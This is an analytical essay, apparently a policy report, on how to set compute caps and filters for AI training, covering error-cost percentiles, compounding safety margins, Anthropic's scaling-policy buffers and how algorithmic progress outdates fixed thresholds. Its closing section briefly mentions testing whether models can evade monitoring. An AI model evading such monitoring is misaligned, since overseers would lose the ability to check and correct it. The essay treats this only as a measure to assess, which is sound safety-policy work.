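Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, concludes that a request for a single-number forecast makes sense only if the person asking also names the quantity they want, such as the mean or median, or the penalty for error. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared several forecasters. One knew exactly how the simulation worked and predicted the mean each day, while another, a pessimist, predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly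 lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). This is possible because predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error, whereas predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error. If the informed forecaster had predicted the median, its average absolute error would have been 0.86, lower than the pessimist's.

### How the costs of error determine the percentile

A newspaper seller who buys copies for $5 and sells them for $7 faces a simpler version of the legislators' problem. The seller loses $5 on each unsold copy but only $2 of profit on each sale missed by running out. The best order is therefore below the median, at the 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 29th, percentile of demand.

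The same reasoning works for a compute cap. Let *a* be the cost of each order of magnitude by which the cap is too high, and *b* the cost of each order of magnitude by which it is too low. Let *p* be the probability that the danger point is below the cap. Now raise the cap by a very small step. With probability *p* the cap was already too high, and the step makes matters worse at the rate *a*. With probability 1 − *p* it was too low, and the step improves matters at the rate *b*. The expected cost is lowest where these effects balance:

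a × p = b × (1 − p), so p = b ÷ (a + b).

If overshooting is 19 times as bad as undershooting, *p* is 1 ÷ 20 and the best cap is at the 5th percentile. Gneiting sets out the general result, including the version with errors measured in orders of magnitude. The best percentile is the same whether losses grow in proportion to the error in orders of magnitude or in plain FLOP, so this method avoids the ambiguity that affects the mean.

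This table applies the rule to the illustrative curve:

| Position of the cap | Distance from the median | Cap | Cost of overshooting relative to undershooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 45,000 times lower | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 99 times |
| 5th percentile | 2,000 times lower | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 19 times |
| 10th percentile | 370 times lower | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 times |
| 25th percentile | 22 times lower | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 times |
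| Median | – | 10²⁷ FLOP | Equal |
| Mean | 40,000 times higher | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP | About one ninetieth |

MIRI argues for a conservative cap but doesn't name a percentile. Its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is near the 7th percentile of this curve, which would be right if overshooting were about 14 times as bad as undershooting. If the curve had the same width but a median of 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would be at the 16th percentile and the ratio would be about 5. With a median of 10²⁸ FLOP, it would be at the 2nd percentile and the ratio would be about 43. Someone who regards extinction as a serious possibility would accept any of these ratios, so the cap is easy to defend if the curve is reasonable, which is harder to establish.

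The width of the forecast distribution matters more than the exact percentile. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 5th lowers the cap by a factor of about five, but doubling the standard deviation from one and a half orders of magnitude to three lowers the 5th percentile by a factor of almost 300. Two people who agree on how bad it would be to set the cap too high or too low can therefore recommend very different caps because one of them is less sure of the forecast. Cotra's forecast is one of the few that give a whole distribution, but it is little help with low percentiles because its floor of 10²³ FLOP assumes the methods of 2020.

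The rule also suggests that a filter threshold should be lower than a cap. If an unnecessary filter does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary ban, and a missed danger does the same harm in both cases, the ratio of the two harms rises from 19 to 190. The best threshold then falls from the 5th percentile to about the 0.5th percentile, which is 8 × 10²¹ FLOP on the illustrative curve. However, no regulator has the staff to examine every model above such a low threshold.

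### If the harm is a fixed catastrophe

The formula assumes that a cap ten thousand times too high does four times as much damage as one that is ten times too high. That is hard to believe of human extinction, which is equally bad by whatever margin the cap missed. Suppose instead that any cap above the danger point leads to a loss of fixed size *D*, while a cap that is too low still costs *b* for each order of magnitude. Raising the cap by a small step now adds to the danger only if the danger point lies within that step. The best cap satisfies

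D × f = b × (1 − p),

where *f* is the probability per order of magnitude at the position of the cap.

With *D* equal to 19 times *b*, the best cap on the illustrative curve is again at about the 5th percentile, but only by coincidence. If the standard deviation were one instead of two, the proportional rule would still give the 5th percentile, but the fixed-catastrophe rule would give the 2nd. With a standard deviation of two and *D* equal to 1,000 times *b*, the best cap is 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the median is more than three million times higher.

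*D* should also reflect how likely a developer is to train the dangerous model if the cap allows it. If that chance is one in ten, a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as losing an order of magnitude of progress counts as 100 times as bad, and the best cap rises to about 10²² FLOP. People who agree on how bad extinction would be may still disagree about this probability.

If a catastrophe does the same harm however far the cap exceeds the danger point, a compromise between two possible danger points is a poor choice. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone discovers a brain-like method that is dangerous at 6 × 10²² FLOP, the total that follows from Byrnes's estimates for a human-level system, and that otherwise present methods become dangerous at 10²⁸. A cap at 10²⁴ would allow the brain-like system, as a cap just below 10²⁸ would, but it would also forbid four orders of magnitude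 of harmless training. The best cap is just below one of the two danger points, and the lower one is better if *D* is more than about 47 times *b*. A cap in between makes sense only if the danger point might also lie somewhere in between, or if a cap that is slightly too high does less harm than one that is much too high.

### What existing models rule out

The illustrative curve does not account for Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and did not cause a catastrophe. The curve puts 44 per cent of the probability below that figure. If Grok 4's record meant that every lower value was safe, a forecaster would delete that part of the curve and rescale the rest. The median would rise to about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the 5th percentile would rise from 5 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶, slightly above Grok 4's total. A very cautious regulator would then set the cap near the frontier.

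Choosing a low percentile therefore doesn't lead to a low cap by itself. Advocates of a low cap also have to explain why the safety of existing models is weak evidence about future models of the same size. They can point out that methods are steadily improving, that one developer's failure to build something dangerous doesn't prove that the best current methods would fail too, and that existing models may have undiscovered capabilities. These are good reasons not to rule out the whole lower part of the curve, but the safety of existing models should still reduce the probability assigned to it. The size of that reduction depends on facts about AI methods and can't be calculated from a formula for weighing trade-offs.

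### Margins that multiply

Forecasters often estimate the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous by multiplying several uncertain quantities, such as how fast the brain computes and how much training a machine needs to match it. If a cautious forecaster uses a low percentile for each quantity, the resulting estimate falls at an even lower percentile, because independent quantities are unlikely to all be very low at once.

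Suppose the danger point is the product of two independent quantities whose uncertainties are equally wide. If the product has a standard deviation of two powers of ten, as in the worked example, each quantity has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, powers of ten. The 5th percentile of each is then about 210 times below its median. A forecaster who multiplies the two 5th percentiles gets a result roughly 45,000 times below the product's median, which is the product's 1st percentile. The product's 5th percentile is only about 2,000 times below its median, so the forecaster has unintentionally lowered the cap by an extra factor of 23. To reach the product's 5th percentile, the forecaster would need to use about the 12th percentile of each quantity.

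With three equally uncertain quantities, the result falls to about the 0.2th percentile, and with four, to about the 0.05th. The compounding is weaker if one quantity accounts for most of the uncertainty, and it disappears if the quantities always rise and fall together. The quantities here probably depend on each other. For example, if the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thinks, it may learn more from each experience, and a machine that matched its speed might need less practice. The two errors would then partly cancel, and combining two low values would give an even lower percentile than if the quantities were independent.

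Margins added for policy reasons can compound in the same way. MIRI wants a margin because the danger point is unknown and methods may improve before an agreement begins, and Heim and Koessler would allow a further factor of ten for techniques that improve a model after training. Each margin is sensible, but anyone who adopts all of them should work out the combined percentile before calling the result a 5 per cent risk.

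### Safety margins in other fields

Toxicologists have long used both statistical lower bounds and multiplicative safety margins. According to FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets exposure limits for toxic chemicals by reviewing the published studies and typically choosing the relevant harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose. The EPA then picks a starting dose, preferably by fitting a statistical model to the data, and applies uncertainty factors to allow for what it doesn't know. These factors are commonly 10 or 3, unless data on the particular chemical justify another value.

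Toxicologists usually set the starting dose at a lower confidence limit rather than the model's best estimate. Suppose the best estimate of the dose that harms a tenth of the animals in a study is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, with a lower limit of 30. Dividing the lower limit by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, gives a final limit of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, about 1/170 of the best estimate. Toxicologists accept some compounding of these cautious choices because the method is simple and the factors stand in for data they could in principle collect.

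Nuclear engineers often use a tolerance limit, which separates two kinds of doubt. Under the common "95/95" standard, they must be 95 per cent confident that their figure covers at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes. To find out how hot reactor fuel might get in an accident, they can run a simulation 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and take the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 runs fall below the true 95th percentile is

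0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5 per cent, so the highest result meets the standard.

Neither method transfers easily to compute. A toxicologist can give animals a harmful dose and an engineer can simulate an accident repeatedly, but nobody can draw 59 danger points at random. Asking 59 experts would produce opinions rather than random draws, and many of those opinions would be based on the same few papers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI may fail in entirely new ways, which makes acceptable levels of risk harder to set. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which collected the views of 166 experts, also says it remains unclear which thresholds are appropriate and how to set them. The compute proposals could still copy one habit from the EPA, whose method keeps the starting dose separate from the allowance for ignorance so that a critic can dispute either one.

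### Anthropic's compute buffer

AI companies have also tried to set a safety margin in units of compute. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined AI Safety Levels (Anthropic 2023). Each level specifies the safeguards that a model with certain dangerous abilities would need. The company promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (its training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold.

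Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger when a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again by the time its effective compute had grown fourfold. It would then still be at least a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the level of concern, and the company could pause training if the safeguards weren't ready.

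A factor of six is much smaller than the factor of 2,000 in the worked example, mainly because Anthropic planned to keep testing its models. The buffer had to cover only the growth between tests, whereas a cap fixed in advance has to cover all the uncertainty about where danger begins. But a small buffer is safe only if the tests can recognise a model trained with a sixth of the compute that would make it dangerous.

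In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy's update page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need numerical predictions later.

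Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the buffer that month. It kept the fourfold increase as a trigger for a full assessment and extended the time limit from three months to six. Instead of applying a fixed factor, the company had to make a case that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, even after outsiders improved it with widely available techniques. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as MIRI would, but lets the developer meet it with evidence about a particular model.

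Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its evidence and safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The new policy has no fixed compute buffer. It also separates what the company will do on its own from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, that models could change suddenly with scale, which a small buffer wouldn't protect against.

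Some proposals apply the margin to risk instead of compute. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that the risk that triggers the third safety level should be a hundred times lower than the risk that triggers the fourth. On the illustrative curve, cutting the chance of a dangerous model by a factor of 100, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, would mean lowering the compute cap by a factor of about 600, not 100.

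### Thresholds compared with the brain

The lifetime anchor offers another way to judge how cautious the proposed figures are. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed implies between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years, with 10²⁴ as the central figure. The table converts the main training thresholds into lifetimes of brain computation:

| Threshold | FLOP | Lifetimes at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
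|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation under Miotti's treaty | 10²¹ | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Approval under the MIRI agreement | 10²² | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| EU indication of a general-purpose model; MIRI limit on further training | 10²³ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Bans in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk; Aguirre's reporting line | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
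| Biden's order; California and New York | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP equals one lifetime of brain computation at the central estimate, and the American threshold equals one lifetime at the top of the range. These matches do not show that the drafters based the thresholds on the brain. The drafters gave other reasons for the numbers or none, and the range is so wide that a match was likely anyway. The thresholds in the table occupy seven consecutive powers of ten, five of which fall within the range, so a drafter who picked one of those powers at random would have had about a 70 per cent chance of a match.

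Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed of a running model needs a different comparison, because it is a rate. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain, the limit is equivalent to

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 brains.

Across Carlsmith's range, the limit allows one system to do as much computation as between 1,000 and 10 million brains. By this measure the limit is very permissive, since it would allow one system to match the population of a city.

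The low end of the lifetime range, 10²² FLOP, is not a low percentile of the danger point, because Carlsmith attached no percentile to the brain speed used to calculate it. A regulator who wanted a brain-based 5th percentile would also have to assign probabilities to how much of the brain's computation a dangerous system needs and how much more practice it needs than a child. The result would depend more on these judgements than on any measurement of neurons.

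### Whether caution would ban ordinary computers

A common objection to low percentiles is that they have no natural stopping point. Some probability of danger remains however low the cap is, so a sufficiently cautious regulator would keep lowering it until it covered ordinary computers.

A gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, running at 50 per cent utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. On the illustrative curve, there is roughly a 1 in 600 chance that the danger point is below that amount, so the proportional rule would set the cap that low only if overshooting were about 600 times as bad as undershooting. The same computer would take almost 400 years to reach the 5th percentile.

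The objection is stronger for someone who uses the brain as a guide. If the median were 10²⁴ FLOP, the central estimate for the brain's lifetime computation, and the curve had the same width, the 5th percentile would be 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One gaming computer could perform that many operations in less than five months. Moderate caution and a plausible reading of the brain estimates would lead to a cap this low, though nobody has proposed one on this basis.

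Under a training cap at that level, people could still own the computer and use it for games or film editing, but inspectors would need some way to check that they weren't training a model on it. This breaks the assumption that every tenfold reduction in the cap adds the same burden. Lowering a cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP affects some companies, while lowering it from 10²² to 10²¹ begins to affect students, hobbyists and scientists, and enforcing it would mean watching private homes. MIRI starts supervision at 10²² FLOP partly for this reason. Once the burden of going lower rises steeply, the best cap stops falling even if the potential harm from AI is enormous.

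A very low cap also prevents less harm than the formula assumes, because people can break it without being noticed. If inspectors can't detect training runs below 10²² FLOP, lowering the cap from 10²² to 10²¹ restrains only people who obey the law. Only someone who treats the harm as infinite would have to set the cap at zero. That person would also have to rule out anything else with a tiny chance of causing catastrophe, including a long delay in developing medicines or defences against a pandemic.

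These replies establish a practical minimum for a cap, but training runs below it could still be dangerous. On the illustrative curve, the chance that the danger point is below 10²² FLOP is about 0.6 per cent. If the median is 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the chance is 16 per cent. Someone who accepts that median can't get the safety they want from a limit on training compute, and would have to rely on controlling chips, restricting research into better methods or preparing for dangerous systems that anyone could build.

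## How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold allows more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, a term that includes better training data. In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies this trend to inspections and calculates that if a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, a developer could train an equally good one in 2024 with about 1,000.

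The price of a given capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips also get cheaper. By the same paper's figures, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with the threefold yearly fall in required compute, that cuts the price about 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3). Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model at the threshold, but only the fall in required compute makes that model more capable. At MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $240 million. After five years at these rates, a developer could get the same capability from 10²⁴ FLOP for about $270,000.

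### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct way to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Researchers pick a model and find later models of about the same capability that took less compute. They keep only those that took less than any before them, and calculate an annual rate from the decline in compute along this sequence. Models released close together can distort the result, since a fivefold reduction in compute between two models a month apart would imply a reduction by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year. Researchers can also hold compute constant, to within a factor of √2, and measure how much more capable the newer models are, which is the change that matters to a regulator with a fixed threshold.

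Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of better methods. For example, a distilled model would look like a large gain in efficiency, although part of its ability comes from the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from.

Ho and colleagues' estimate may also be too high, especially for small models. It implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) can account for about 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year. The gain depends heavily on scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it could be as little as 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. At the scale of the largest models of 2023, 72 per cent of the gain (measured logarithmically) came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better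 balance between model size and the amount of data.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is much closer to the scale of the largest models than to 10¹⁶, so most of the larger gain probably applies to it. But if one design change accounts for most of a decade's progress, a smooth annual rate is a poor estimate of progress in any particular year. A cap that falls on a fixed schedule could be too strict for several years and then, after one discovery, far too loose.

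### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token before any later training, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

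Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

Compute requirements may not now be falling seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. Similarly, the forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of research and several larger runs then produced results within months. If so, the steep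 line shows OpenAI catching up and may not last. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Companies keep secret most of the information needed to determine how fast progress is now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The 2026 data therefore suggest that progress has sped up but don't provide a new annual rate. Threefold a year is still a reasonable figure for calculations, though the true rate could be well above or below it.

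### What this does to a cap

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a cap of *C* FLOP allows after *t* years what would have taken

C × rᵗ

when the cap began. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a threefold annual fall and five years, that is

10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or almost half of what Grok 4 took. To hold capability constant instead, regulators would have to divide the cap by three every year. That means halving it every ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about every eight months. The results are very sensitive to the rate:

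| Annual fall in compute for the same capability | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after five years | Time between halvings | Cap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (20-fold in a decade) | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 months | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2.25-fold (3,360-fold in a decade) | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
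| 10-fold (for illustration) | 10²⁹ FLOP | 4 months | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

A cap that keeps falling soon becomes impossible to enforce. If MIRI's cap fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which supervision now begins, in a little over four years. A year later, the largest undeclared cluster the agreement allows, 16 H100s, could exceed the cap in about two and a half days. The agreement relies on this taking two years. To keep the delay at two years after five years of cuts, inspectors would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to less than a tenth of one chip.

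### Why filters rise while caps fall

Training runs have grown about four- to fivefold a year, so regulators who want a filter to cover only the largest models have to keep raising it. Suppose that a filter and a cap both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that each year the largest runs grow fourfold and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third. After two years the filter should be at 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap at 1.1 × 10²⁴, a factor of 144 apart. After five years the factor would be about 250,000. If a legislature uses one number for both purposes, any revision will therefore make it worse for one of them.

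Frontier training runs don't always use more compute than earlier ones. Transformer notes that if GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, twenty times Epoch AI's estimate for it. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed much higher figures.

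The disclosure came during a debate over a federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had warned in October that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure may still be right for the largest models, since McCandlish spoke only of most of Anthropic's models.

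McCandlish, by contrast, argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs misses some highly capable models, and that relying on it left this year's attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an account by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient.

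Erben and colleagues want to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ for almost the opposite reason, to keep older models out. Both proposals suit their purposes. A threshold meant to catch the largest models should rise, but one meant to catch the most capable models may have to fall if efficient developers reach the frontier with less compute. The lower figure also covers many more models, as Kumar and Manning's forecast shows, and Anthropic's restriction to large developers only partly solves this.

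### How fast regulators can revise a threshold

Kumar and Manning point out that European officials can raise or lower their threshold, and American export officials had the same power under the AI Diffusion Framework. But the Commission has not changed its threshold in the three years since the EU agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If efficiency triples every year, 10²⁵ FLOP now achieves what 2.7 × 10²⁶ would have achieved then. The Commission would have had to cut the threshold to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to hold capability constant, or raise it to 10²⁶ to keep pace with the largest known training run.

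Treaty drafts provide for quicker changes. Under Miotti's annual review, algorithmic progress would loosen a cap about threefold between revisions. Emergency changes under the MIRI agreement take effect at once, which is fast enough if the technical body notices the discovery that makes them necessary. Dalrymple's proposal would raise the cap daily, which would add to the effect of algorithmic progress instead of offsetting it.

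Industry pressure also affects the two kinds of rule differently. Raising a filter relieves companies of duties, and France and Germany have already asked for that. Lowering a cap bans something companies were allowed to do the month before, and under the MIRI agreement both the United States and China would have to approve it. Failing to revise a cap is also worse than failing to revise a filter, because an outdated cap gradually permits what it was meant to prevent, while an outdated filter wastes regulators' time on ordinary models.

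### Whether research restrictions could help

MIRI would avoid most of these revisions by banning research into better training methods. Even a ban that only slowed progress would help. If compute requirements fell by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year instead of 3, then after five years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with today's methods, instead of 2.4 × 10²⁶. Regulators would have to halve the cap every 15 months instead of every eight.

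The history of the transformer gives some reason to hope that a cap on training would slow the algorithmic progress that makes a fixed threshold outdated. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might have missed much of its value. A cap would likewise make it harder to discover methods that only help in very large runs. But such methods matter less under a cap, since nobody could legally use them at that scale.

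The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much people can achieve in small experiments. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a cumulative speedup of 33 times. METR very roughly estimated that each 1 per cent speedup took 16 hours of work. At that rate, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so part of the gain comes from using the chips better, and some of the tricks may not help larger models. A research ban would still be hard to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find research that needs so little equipment.

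AI may soon do more of this research. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version of the speedrun, the best improved it by only about 1 to 1.5 per cent. But Pachocki reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks many rapid advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027. Recommendations published by California's governor would let the state cap the compute a company uses to have AI do AI research, though Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of them is law yet. Such a cap could prevent a sudden acceleration, but a fixed threshold would still go out of date because human researchers would be free to continue.

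Another proposed framework, Plan A, would publish new methods instead of suppressing them, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. After McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored clusters might already be enough or soon would be. This is less of a concern for now, because 10,000 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation would still need almost eight months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments can probably find a cluster of that size. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after two years about 1,100 chips could do equivalent training in the same time, and publishing the methods would make those gains available to everyone.

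### What a training total leaves out

All these calculations assume that capability comes from training. Much of the recent improvement came after pretraining, when developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, to teach models to reason at length. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

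A law that counts only pretraining compute would miss the compute used for reinforcement learning. Legislators can fix this by defining training compute to include both, as the AI Act's cumulative total does. That definition would still leave out the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time someone asks it a question. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four capability measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed to the speedup.

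METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output. That might explain why OpenAI's loss fell abruptly in 2026 while general indices of capability stayed on their earlier trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this only as a hypothesis. If it is right, two models trained with the same amount of compute could perform similarly on short answers but very differently on long tasks.

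Inference can use large amounts of compute. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each visual puzzle in one test. At that rate, 1,000 to 10,000 puzzles would use 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the European training threshold, without adding anything to the model's training total. Splitting a task among many copies of a model does not add to the training total either, though a hundred thousand copies can do far more work in a day than one.

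Distillation creates a different kind of gap, because European law does not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Counting it would make the total better reflect the source of the smaller model's abilities. But this would require records of which models produced which data, and companies that use a rival's model have no access to its compute figures.

### Rules that count more than training

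A rule that covered all of this would have to add up every stage of training, including the compute used for models that supplied data. It would need a separate limit for use, because a total that included use would eventually put every popular model over the threshold. That limit would have to apply to all the computation working on a task, however many copies or models share it. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would do part of this. But a rate limit also goes out of date as methods improve, and inspectors can't tell from a data centre's total activity whether it is running one large task or serving a million customers.

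Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss doesn't loosen as pretraining methods improve, because a developer with better methods reaches it with fewer operations. But companies measure loss on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't capture the gains from longer reasoning. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Such a limit could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

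Kaplan would instead combine a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. These measures would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But the first two require a trained model, and people who want a cap chose compute because they think waiting until a model is trained may be too late.
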